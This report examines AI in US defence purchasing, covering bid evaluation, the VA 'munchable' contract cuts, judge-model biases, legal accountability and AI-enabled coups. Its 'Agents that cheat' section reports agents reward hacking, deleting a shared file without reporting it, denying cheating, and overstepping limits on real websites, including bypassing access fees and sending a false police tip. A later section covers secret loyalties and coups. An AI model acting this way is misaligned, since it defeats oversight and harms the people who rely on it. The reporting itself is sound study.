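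| Bid evaluation | Mostly experiments | Prices, deadlines and missing documents | Technical merit |
| Price analysis | Software can compare quotes with past prices | The arithmetic and the past prices | A fair price for a weapon nobody has built before |
| Security approval | Automatic scans, and a pilot for classifying documents | Known software flaws and wrong settings | How much remaining risk to accept |
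| Software verification | Machine-checked proofs | Whether a proof is valid | Whether it proves the right thing |
| Audit | Statistical searches for rigged bids | Whether a payment matches the contract | Whether an odd pattern is fraud |

Figures on time saved are scarce, and some of the best concern simple automation. Around 2020 the US Army introduced a program called DORA, which gathers records from federal databases so that a contracting officer can judge whether a company is fit to hold a contract. The Army said DORA cut the task from about an hour to about five minutes. That saves less than an hour in a purchase that may take months.

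In late 2024, the British government tested Microsoft's AI assistant on drafting and other office work. About 20,000 civil servants used it and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or roughly 5 percent of an eight-hour day. These were the users' own estimates, and a smaller evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no clear evidence that the saved time made staff more productive. Models have improved greatly since then, so the true saving may now be much higher. The Pentagon is in a good position to measure it because more than two million people use its chatbot site.

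### A pilot for classified information

Secrecy rules slow many defence purchases because a company cannot build to a requirement it is not allowed to read. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), that uses AI to help decide what level of secrecy information needs. The trial is to begin on a small scale within six months, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*.

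Hundreds of designated officials now make the original decisions about what to classify. The Air Force says they work with outdated tools, make many errors and often classify too much. The Pentagon also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all such decisions across the Pentagon.

People could not check every page, because at one page a minute, 140 million pages would take about 1,170 people a year of full-time reading. They could check a random sample instead, but finding no errors in 3,000 pages would show only that the error rate was probably below 1 in 1,000, which still allows for up to 140,000 wrongly marked pages.

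A sample would also miss secrets that can be learned only by combining documents. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that an adversary might piece together something sensitive from many individually harmless documents. He thinks automation could reduce mislabelling and that most information is probably not sensitive enough for an error to matter much, but he warned that AI could also make mistakes faster.

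Errors in the other direction, toward classifying too much, would harm oversight. The Pentagon kept Replicator's delivery figures secret, and Ukraine classified the audits that found $1.2 billion in losses. A system that learns from officials who classify too much could do the same on a much larger scale. A useful trial would have to compare the system with careful human reviewers, not just with old decisions that the Air Force considers unreliable. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models the pilot would use.

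### Contracts marked "munchable"

The best-documented use of AI on real contracts went badly. In 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to former US service members, was preparing to cancel contracts. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that used AI to find contracts the department could do without. ProPublica reported that he had no experience in health care or government.

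The program gave a language model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract, only a few pages, and asked it to label the contract "munchable" or not. If the description of the work came later, the model never received it. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

Some of the errors were factual. The model listed more than a thousand contracts as worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Those values would total more than $34 billion, so adding them up should have raised suspicion. The government also records contract values in a public database, so a program could have looked them up instead of relying on the model.

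Other mistakes came from asking the model for a judgement it lacked the information to make. Lavingia instructed it to cut anything not "directly supporting patient care", and it flagged internet service, according to ProPublica. A hospital cannot run without internet access, but a contract for network equipment may never mention patients. A more capable model might have avoided this mistake, but a few pages still would not have shown whether a clinic had another supplier or whether staff could take over the work.

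Lavingia acknowledged mistakes but said that others checked the contracts before they were cancelled, and the department said that its own employees made the decisions. ProPublica reported that staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract. The cancelled contracts included one for gene-sequencing equipment used in cancer research and another for tools to improve nursing care, according to *From the Panama Papers to the Epstein Files*, a GIJN notice for a webinar on investigative reporting.

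It is unclear how many of the cancellations happened because of the program. ProPublica reports that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than were on the department's lists, which also contained significant errors. It also reports that two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and the use of AI. Without a list showing what the program recommended, who reviewed each recommendation and what they decided, an investigator cannot tell whether the reviewers corrected the program's errors or approved them.

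### Language models as judges of bids

A big competition can produce thousands of pages of proposals, so a model that ranked them could save a lot of reading. But researchers have tested models as judges mostly on shorter texts, asking them to choose the better of two answers to a question.

A language model judging two answers should reach the same verdict whichever order they appear in. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2023 by generating two similar answers to each of 80 questions and showing each pair to three models in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46 percent and an early version of Claude in 24 percent. The early Claude chose whichever answer came first in 75 percent of cases. The test was hard because the same model had written both answers and they were often close in quality, but bids in a close competition may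 be similar too.

Length also affected the verdicts. The researchers took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each by repeating its list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude each rated the padded version higher 21 times out of 23, and GPT-4 did so twice. In a 2025 study, Walter Laurito and colleagues found that models choosing between products favoured descriptions written by other models more often than human judges did. A company that writes its own proposals could therefore lose to one that uses AI, even if its product is just as good. Bidders may also be able to influence an AI evaluator deliberately, so an agency should test for that before relying on the evaluator.

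On general questions, GPT-4 agreed with human judges just over 80 percent of the time, about as often as the judges agreed with each other. Agreement was lower in specialised fields. In a 2024 study by Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues, experts and an AI judge chose between pairs of answers. Dietitians agreed with the AI judge 68 percent of the time and mental health professionals 64 percent, where random choice would have produced about 50 percent. Experts also disagree among themselves, so not every mismatch was the model's mistake.

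All of these judges are now several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about the models of December 2026. The method is still useful because an agency can apply it to any model. Five bids make ten pairs, so checking every pair in both orders takes 20 comparisons, which software can do in minutes. If the model's ranking changes with the order, it is unreliable and a person should decide.

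A model can rank bids consistently and still rank them wrongly. An agency could run old competitions through a model and check whether the bids it ranked highest turned out well, but only the winners carried out the work, so nobody can know how a losing company that the model favoured would have performed.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

The usual answer to these problems is to let AI advise and a person decide. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this arrangement with 27 radiologists, who read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 45.5 percent. These gaps include both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice,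 but they show that even experts often accepted a wrong answer they could have checked against the image.

In a task closer to bid evaluation, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés with the help of AI. Recruiters given better AI assessed the résumés less accurately than those given worse AI, apparently because they put in less effort. If the same happens in procurement, a more accurate tool could weaken human review, and an agency that measured only the tool's accuracy would not notice.

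Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in child benefit cases, which may have made them more cautious. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends might have approved a colleague's recommendations just as quickly, but the colleague would not have handled 2,000 contracts with the same faulty instructions.

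People can also trust software too little. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that looked for flaws in the tasks the company used to train its models, such as ways to pass by cheating. A person had to rule on each warning. By the spring of 2026 new tasks were arriving faster than the company could vet them, and reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer.

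One remedy is to have reviewers write down their own view before they see the software's. This makes their judgment more independent but loses most of the time the software saves. Agencies could do this for a random sample of purchases and for the most expensive ones. They could also mix in cases with known errors, as Dratsch did, to measure how many their reviewers catch.

### Agents that cheat

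An AI agent can search websites, edit files and fill in forms as well as give advice. It may also find a way to pass a check without doing the job. NIST, the US standards agency, describes how training can lead models to unintended solutions that still earn a high reward, a problem called reward hacking. For example, an agent told to produce a contract file that passes a compliance check might fill in every box without having done the market research.

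In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the company repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

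The figures below come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The choice of model clearly matters a great deal, but even low rates of cheating add up over a long process. If a purchase involved 20 separate tasks and an agent cheated on 0.8 percent of them, about 15 percent of purchases would involve cheating at least once. At 4.1 percent, more than half would. This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and as tempting as Gray Swan's, but real paperwork may offer more or fewer chances to cheat.

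Asking an agent whether it cheated may not help. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it.

Agents have also overstepped limits on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of incident. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, bypassed fee or access-token requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip claiming to have seen someone matching the description, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic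 says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal effects. Its report does not give a rate, so the cases do not show how common such behaviour is. But they resemble things a purchasing agent would do every day, such as looking for prices on websites that charge for access and submitting forms that bind the government. The safest arrangement is to let an agent prepare orders but give it no means of sending them.

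Having one AI check another's work can reduce cheating but does not eliminate it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34 percent still cheated. On a new problem, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

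An office that lets many agents share files should therefore both mark a rejected cheat as wrong and remove it from the shared record. It also needs some checks that the agents cannot see, much as auditors do not announce which invoices they will examine.

### Looking for rigged bids

Software has a better record when it is used to flag suspicious patterns for investigators to judge. In a rigged tender, the companies agree on who will win, and the others submit bids meant to lose. These losing bids are often close together, with an unusually large gap between the lowest of them and the winning bid. In a 2019 study, Martin Huber and David Imhof trained machine-learning models on measures like these from Swiss construction tenders, some of them from known cartels. The models correctly classified more than 80 percent of tenders they had not been trained on.

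That accuracy is good enough to guide an investigation but not to punish anyone. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 tenders are rigged and the software is right 80 percent of the time for both rigged and honest ones. It will flag 40 rigged tenders and 190 honest ones, so about five out of six flagged tenders will be honest. Investigators can still find most of the rigged ones by checking 230 files instead of 1,000. The software learns only from cartels that somebody has caught, however, and it needs several bids to compare, so it would have had nothing to analyse in the Sentinel contract.

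Electronic procurement shows that automation can help even when the software makes no judgements. India and Indonesia moved tenders for public works online at different times in different regions, so a 2016 study by Sean Lewis-Faupel and colleagues could compare places that had switched with those that had not. They found no sign that governments paid lower prices, but road quality improved in India, projects in Indonesia had shorter delays, and winning companies more often came from outside the region. A likely reason is that companies no longer had to collect the documents from a local office, where an official could favour a friend by turning strangers away.

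### What a software proof guarantees

A formal proof can show how a program behaves on every input of a given kind, not just the ones testers try, but writing one used to take experts years. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that, in a project with a company called Theorem, Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and had also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

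Claude's proofs build on fuzz testing, in which a small test program feeds a library huge numbers of partly random inputs to try to make it crash. They cover 239 of these test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. This guarantee is valuable because attackers often break into systems through memory errors.

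A formal proof is also hard to fake. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because a separate proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is small enough for people to verify thoroughly. An agent could cheat only by changing the statement it was proving, so a person needs to read that statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

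A proof guarantees nothing outside its stated limits. These proofs do not cover parts of a library that the test programs never run. They also assume a mathematical model of one type of chip, RISC-V, running Linux, so a fault in the real hardware could still cause a crash. Most importantly, a program that never crashes can still be wrong; for example, a function that converts map coordinates could pass such a proof and return the wrong location every time.

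Engineers could also prove the conversion correct, because mathematicians can define the right answer exactly. Kleppmann argues that the difficult part then becomes stating the property you want. Nobody can write such a definition for "this image contains an enemy tank", so the recognition model inside a targeting system would still need trials with real images, including some taken in snow. A program office could ask for a proof about the code around the model, for example that it never passes a target to a weapon until a person has pressed the approval button, but this wouldn't show that the person had looked at the target first.

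## Who answers for an automated purchase

A contracting officer approves a US government purchase by signing the contract, and is responsible for it even if software wrote the requirement and compared the bids. The law is fairly clear about this responsibility, but it does much less to make sure the officer understands the decision.

### What only officials may do

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal buying, lets contracting officers bind the government only within limits that a superior has put in writing (*1.602-1 Authority*, 2026). Before signing, the officer must make sure the contract meets every legal requirement and has every necessary approval. If someone without authority places an order, the government generally doesn't have to honour it unless an authorized official later approves it. A supplier that accepts an order from an AI agent acting outside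 its permissions might therefore never get paid.

Some work is "inherently governmental", which means only government officials may do it. In procurement, this includes deciding what to buy, voting on which bidder should win and awarding the contract.

The Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing the government to spend more than Congress has provided, and a related law restricts money to the purposes Congress chose. An official who knowingly breaks the Antideficiency Act can go to prison for up to two years. Officials are almost never prosecuted, but violations can end careers, and the department has to report them to Congress.

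In a large negotiated purchase, a selecting official picks the winner and must record the reasons. The official may use other people's analysis, but the rule Tillipman quotes in *Abdicated Judgment* requires the decision to represent the official's own "independent judgment". A losing bidder can protest to GAO or sue in the US Court of Federal Claims, where judges look for a rational connection between the facts and the choice. GAO and inspectors general can demand the records, and congressional committees can question the officials under oath.

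### What the rules allow software to do

The regulation defines a contracting officer as a person, so software cannot be one. But an officer can set the terms in advance and let software apply them. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts and supplies, has used software for years to compare quotes and award small orders automatically. The officials who set the terms can explain these awards, because the software follows fixed rules.

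The law is less settled when a language model, which doesn't follow fixed rules, judges which design is better. Officials wrote the list of inherently governmental functions to stop agencies from handing decisions to contractors. A rule proposed in June 2026 would move these functions into the regulation's part on service contracts, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). It is unclear how far an official may rely on a model's ranking, or whether a company whose model ranks the bids is doing work reserved for officials.

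The White House budget office told agencies in 2025 to identify "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Civilian agencies must disclose such uses to bidders and manage the risks, but the Pentagon is exempt, as the procurement lawyer Timm (2026) explains in *Disclosure for thee but not for me*. He found more than 50 uses of AI in civilian agencies' procurement and administration, and the agencies had labelled only one of them high-impact. The few solicitations that warned bidders about AI all came from the Pentagon, despite the exemption.

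US Special Operations Command said that AI might summarise proposals and highlight their strengths and weaknesses, but that the government "will not delegate decision-making authority to any AI tool", according to Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* This keeps the final decision with a person, but an official who sees only the strengths that AI picked out may have little left to decide.

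The government is rewriting the whole regulation, so the wording about independent judgment could change. Courts would still require a reasoned decision, because that requirement comes from a statute, the Administrative Procedure Act.

### An award in one day

Suppose an Army command urgently needs $40 million worth of drone jammers. An AI system drafts the requirement, ranks five bids and recommends a winner, and a contracting officer signs the contract the same day.

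This would normally be illegal, however fast the software was. An agency generally has to advertise a large purchase for 15 days and then give companies at least 30 days to bid, though it can buy commercial products faster. The Army would need to use an exception for urgent purchases, which also lets it limit the competition to a few suppliers.

| Step | Who could explain it | Who could challenge it, and when |
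|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m.: AI drafts the requirement | The unit that needs the jammers, if someone there checked the draft | A supplier, until bids close at 1 p.m. |
| 2 p.m.: AI ranks the bids | Evaluators, if they read the bids themselves | A losing bidder, usually within 10 days of learning of a mistake |
| 3 p.m.: AI recommends a winner | The selecting official, who must give independent reasons | A losing bidder, with the same deadline |
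| 5 p.m.: The officer signs | The contracting officer | Auditors and Congress, usually months or years later |

The requirement would be the hardest step to challenge. If the AI had copied a specification that only one company could meet, other companies would have a few hours to notice and file a protest. A company that missed the competition would have trouble protesting later. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against an AI company that had challenged an intelligence agency's purchase without bidding on it, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

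A losing bidder could still protest the award, but the Army could let work continue during GAO's 100-day review if it found the need urgent and compelling. It probably would, since urgency was its reason for buying in a day. By the time GAO ruled, troops might already be using the jammers, and the bidder might recover only some of its costs even if it won. Faster awards therefore make protests less useful, even without a change in the law.

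### A lawsuit over alleged AI errors

A dispute about White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico shows how hard it can be to find out what AI did. The Army asked for bids on support services in May 2025 and chose Southwest Range Services for $449 million, although TRAX International had bid $29 million less. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) records that the Army admitted it had mistakenly assigned a weakness to TRAX's proposal. Evaluators had criticised a plan to reassign staff by copying the range's organisation, which TRAX had not proposed.

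GAO rejected the protest in May 2026 because the selecting official had not relied on the false weakness. Its decision does not mention AI. In late July TRAX sued, alleging that the mistake was a "classic AI hallucination" that no evaluator had checked, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026). TRAX also says the records don't show whether people or an AI tool identified the winner's strengths. The Army declined to comment.

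People misread proposals too, so the mistake does not prove that the Army used AI. In another case, a company accused a Pentagon agency of letting AI evaluate bids but dropped the claim before GAO ruled in January 2026. According to Timm, nobody had won or lost a protest on this issue as of July. Companies cannot easily prove that AI caused an error if agencies don't record when they use it.

GAO's reasoning could make it riskier for an official to copy an AI's ranking. The Army could call its error harmless because the selecting official had given other reasons for the choice. But if an official adopts an entire AI report, any serious error in it may have affected the result.

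### Signing without reading

If the five bids for the jammers were 200 pages each, reading them at two minutes a page would take about 33 hours. An official could read a 50-page AI report on them in under two hours. The official could then sign the same day, but wouldn't have time to check the bids for anything the report missed. Experiments with radiologists and recruiters suggest that even professionals often defer to AI in this position.

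Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, describes an understaffed official who finds no obvious errors in such a report and adopts it as the government's decision. She thinks an award made with AI can still be lawful, because officials have always relied on teams of evaluators. The selecting official could divide the bids among several readers, or read only the passages that separate the top two. But someone has to independently write down why the better bid is worth its price.

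The Army contracting official Matthew Jewell, writing on the military's media service DVIDS, recommends that AI produce 70 to 90 percent of a document before a professional questions and completes it. This is sensible for routine paperwork but riskier for the reasons behind an award, because a professional can correct a plausible argument without deciding whether it is right.

### Reasons that nobody can reconstruct

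An official may review a model's recommendation carefully and still be unable to explain it. Members of an evaluation team can answer questions about why they marked a proposal down. A model can also write an explanation, but it may not match what produced the ranking.

AI can also make a weak record look thorough by filling an evaluation file with tables and analysis that no official understands well enough to defend. Commercial licences add to the difficulty by restricting the buyer's access to logs and training data, and Tillipman says agencies rarely press for more access.

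Agencies already lose cases because of poor records. In January 2026, GAO upheld two companies' protests against a Defense Intelligence Agency award because the agency had documented its decision inadequately and treated bidders unequally, according to SmallGovCon's *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency's Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation*. AI could help by linking every rating to a passage in the bid, which is one of Tillipman's proposed conditions. The others are that people can read the AI's reasons, that these reasons follow the published criteria, and that evaluators can question or reject them.

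### Advice from the seller's model

The Pentagon might ask a model to compare AI products, including one from the model's own maker. The law treats this as a conflict of interest when the adviser is human. GAO recognizes a possible conflict when a firm must assess its own work, or make recommendations about its own products or a competitor's.

A company needs "hard facts", not just suspicion, to win a protest on these grounds. A human adviser may leave such evidence in an email or a record of payments. A model's training data could lead it to favour its maker slightly without anyone intending it, and the bias might show up only across hundreds of comparisons. An agency could look for this bias by swapping the companies' names in old bids and checking whether the ranking changes.

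The safest rule would be to keep a company's model out of any competition in which the company or a close rival is bidding. That is hard if only a few companies make models good enough for the work and all of them sell to the Pentagon. In that case, the agency should use at least two models from different companies and have people examine the cases where the models disagree.

A December 2025 memo from the White House budget office relies partly on suppliers to evaluate their own AI for bias, as Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*. Suppliers know their models best, but they have little reason to look hard for a bias that wins them business.

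### Officials who can refuse

An official can stop an unlawful purchase by refusing to sign, and can report it to an auditor or Congress. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that the need for other people's cooperation has always limited anyone trying to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state. If AI could do their work, a small group could seize power without them.

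They describe three dangers. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that then passes its tests and spreads through the government. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for planning, cyberattacks or weapons design. In all three, the AI does what somebody wants, so the danger exists even if AI can be made perfectly obedient.

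The armed forces acquire AI systems through procurement, and procurement staff are among the people who can refuse an order. Suppose a president wants drones to spy on political opponents and orders officials to pay for them with money meant for aircraft repairs. Today budget officers, lawyers and a contracting officer would all have to cooperate. If ten people were involved and each had a 20 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refused would be 89 percent. If software did everything except the final signature, only one person could refuse, and the chance would be 20 percent.

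This exaggerates the protection that ten people provide, because officials influence each other and a leader can replace those who refuse. But replacing them takes time and attracts attention.

One objection is that automating the procurement office would not by itself let anyone take over a country, because a coup needs physical force and people still operate nearly all weapons. The objection is strong today, but it will weaken if militaries buy large numbers of autonomous weapons.

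Critics can also argue that officials are an unreliable check, because many obey unlawful orders and some obstruct lawful ones from elected leaders. Software that compared every order with the appropriations laws might refuse unlawful ones more consistently than an employee who fears being fired. But whoever controls the software could remove that check from every purchase at once.

A third objection is that legitimate leaders may find it harder to control AI that refuses orders. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to adopt rules against helping with coups, including in government contracts. The Pentagon might see such terms as a threat to its command, as it did with Anthropic's limits. However, 17 former officials have asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling in that case, Vincent reported in October 2026. A narrow rule that an AI must not help anyone evade Congress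 or the courts would interfere less with lawful operations than a supplier's general right to object.

Readers of the report also debated whether a coup by people would make a takeover by AI less likely. One commenter thought a coup would make a takeover more likely, because the plotters would have to trust AI with great power and would have few people left to control it.

Nobody knows when AI could replace enough people for any of this to happen. But keeping several officials with real power to refuse is a small burden, and bringing them back would be difficult once a government had learned to work without them.

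### The case for more automation

Supporters of automation can point out that human decisions are also hard to reconstruct. An evaluator may forget why a proposal seemed weak, or invent a respectable reason for preferring a friend's company. Software can log every document it receives and every result it produces. If the agency keeps the exact model, an auditor can change one detail in a bid and run the evaluation again, which is impossible with a human panel.

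David Smalley, who works for the defence AI company Seekr, argues for this kind of system in *Evaluating contract bids with AI?* (Smalley, 2026). He wants evidence for every output, continuous tests, a lasting record of what the system did, and a way for companies to challenge it. He has an interest in the answer because his employer sells AI to the military, but these would be useful requirements to place on his industry.

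Software can also apply simple rules evenly, whereas a tired evaluator may overlook a missing form in one bid and reject another for the same fault. The General Services Administration, which buys for many civilian agencies, has a tool called CALI that checks proposals for missing forms and unmet requirements, according to the National Law Review.

The strongest argument is that auditors could use software to check every purchase. Suppose an agency signs 100,000 contracts a year and 100 of them are unlawful. Auditors who read a random 1 percent would read 1,000 contracts and expect to find one that was unlawful. If software flagged 80 percent of the unlawful contracts and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the others, auditors would have about 2,100 contracts to read, and 80 of those would be unlawful.

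These benefits depend on what the records contain. A log shows what the software did but not whether its judgement was sound, and an audit of the files will miss a bribe that left no trace in them. Software also applies a bad rule consistently, as the Department of Veterans Affairs found when a program labelled its contracts "munchable". The case for automating checks on purchases is therefore much stronger than the case for automating the decisions.

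### Safeguards and the time they take

The times below are rough estimates for the jammer purchase, and nobody has measured them.

| Safeguard | Time added | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named human approval by level of risk | One to five days for the jammers, minutes for office supplies | Officials may sign without reading |
| Independent model for audit | About an hour, plus a day if people have to settle a disagreement | Both models may make the same mistake |
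| Spending caps | None below the cap, a day or more above it | Buyers may split orders |
| Automatic expiry of emergency powers | None at first, then days or weeks of work for each renewal | Renewal may become routine |
| Testing budgets tied to fielding budgets | None if testers are ready, months if the agency has to hire them | Money may not buy enough skilled staff |
| Legislators' access to classified purchases | None for reports afterwards, several days for advance notice | Members cannot discuss what they learn in public |

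If approval took three days and the audit one, the award would take five days instead of one. Delivery of stocked goods in Ukraine's marketplace takes eight days on average, so troops would wait 13 days instead of nine. The four extra days could matter in a battle, but 13 days is still very fast by procurement standards.

Approval by a named official is the most important safeguard, provided that the official's rank depends on what the product does as well as what it costs. At the Commerce Department, the Commerce Acquisition Regulation already moves the choice of supplier from the contracting officer to a more senior official at $10 million. A cheap targeting program needs senior approval more than an expensive order of tyres does. For the riskiest purchases, a lawyer and a budget officer should each have to approve separately, so that one loyal official could not push an unlawful order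 through.

An audit model should come from a different company than the model it checks. It should also have access to the original bids, because an audit model that reads only the first model's summary cannot find what the summary left out. Its findings should go to an inspector general or another body outside the program.

A spending cap needs to cover an agent's total spending as well as each order. With only a limit of $250,000 per order, an agent could place 200 orders of $240,000 and spend $48 million. The payment system should enforce the cap on the total, so that the agent cannot change it.

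Emergency powers could expire after 90 days unless a senior official or Congress renewed them. Requiring Congress to renew them would be a stronger check, but a political dispute like the one over the fiscal 2027 authorization act could then leave troops without supplies. One solution would be to let signed contracts continue while blocking new ones. Expiry can also remove safeguards. The proposed rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation includes a review of whether provisions not required by statute or executive order should lapse after five years, though they would stay in force until officials formally removed them.

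Setting the testing budget as a share of fielding money would prevent the Pentagon from buying more systems while cutting the staff who test them. At 5 percent, a $1.1 billion program like Drone Dominance would provide $55 million for tests. But a fixed share wouldn't always match the testing needed, because copies of a tested drone need little extra testing, while a free update to a targeting model may need a lot. The formula should therefore also count major model updates.

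Legislators need access to classified purchases because the public cannot judge them and losing bidders may know little about them. The Truman Committee could visit factories and ask citizens for evidence, but examining a secret contract requires a clearance. Congress would need cleared staff who understand AI, and the right to see error rates and records of who approved each purchase. For urgent orders, a report to Congress within a few days after the order would cause no delay. For a new kind of autonomous weapon, or any system meant for use inside the United States, advance notice would justify a wait of several days because Congress could still refuse to fund it.
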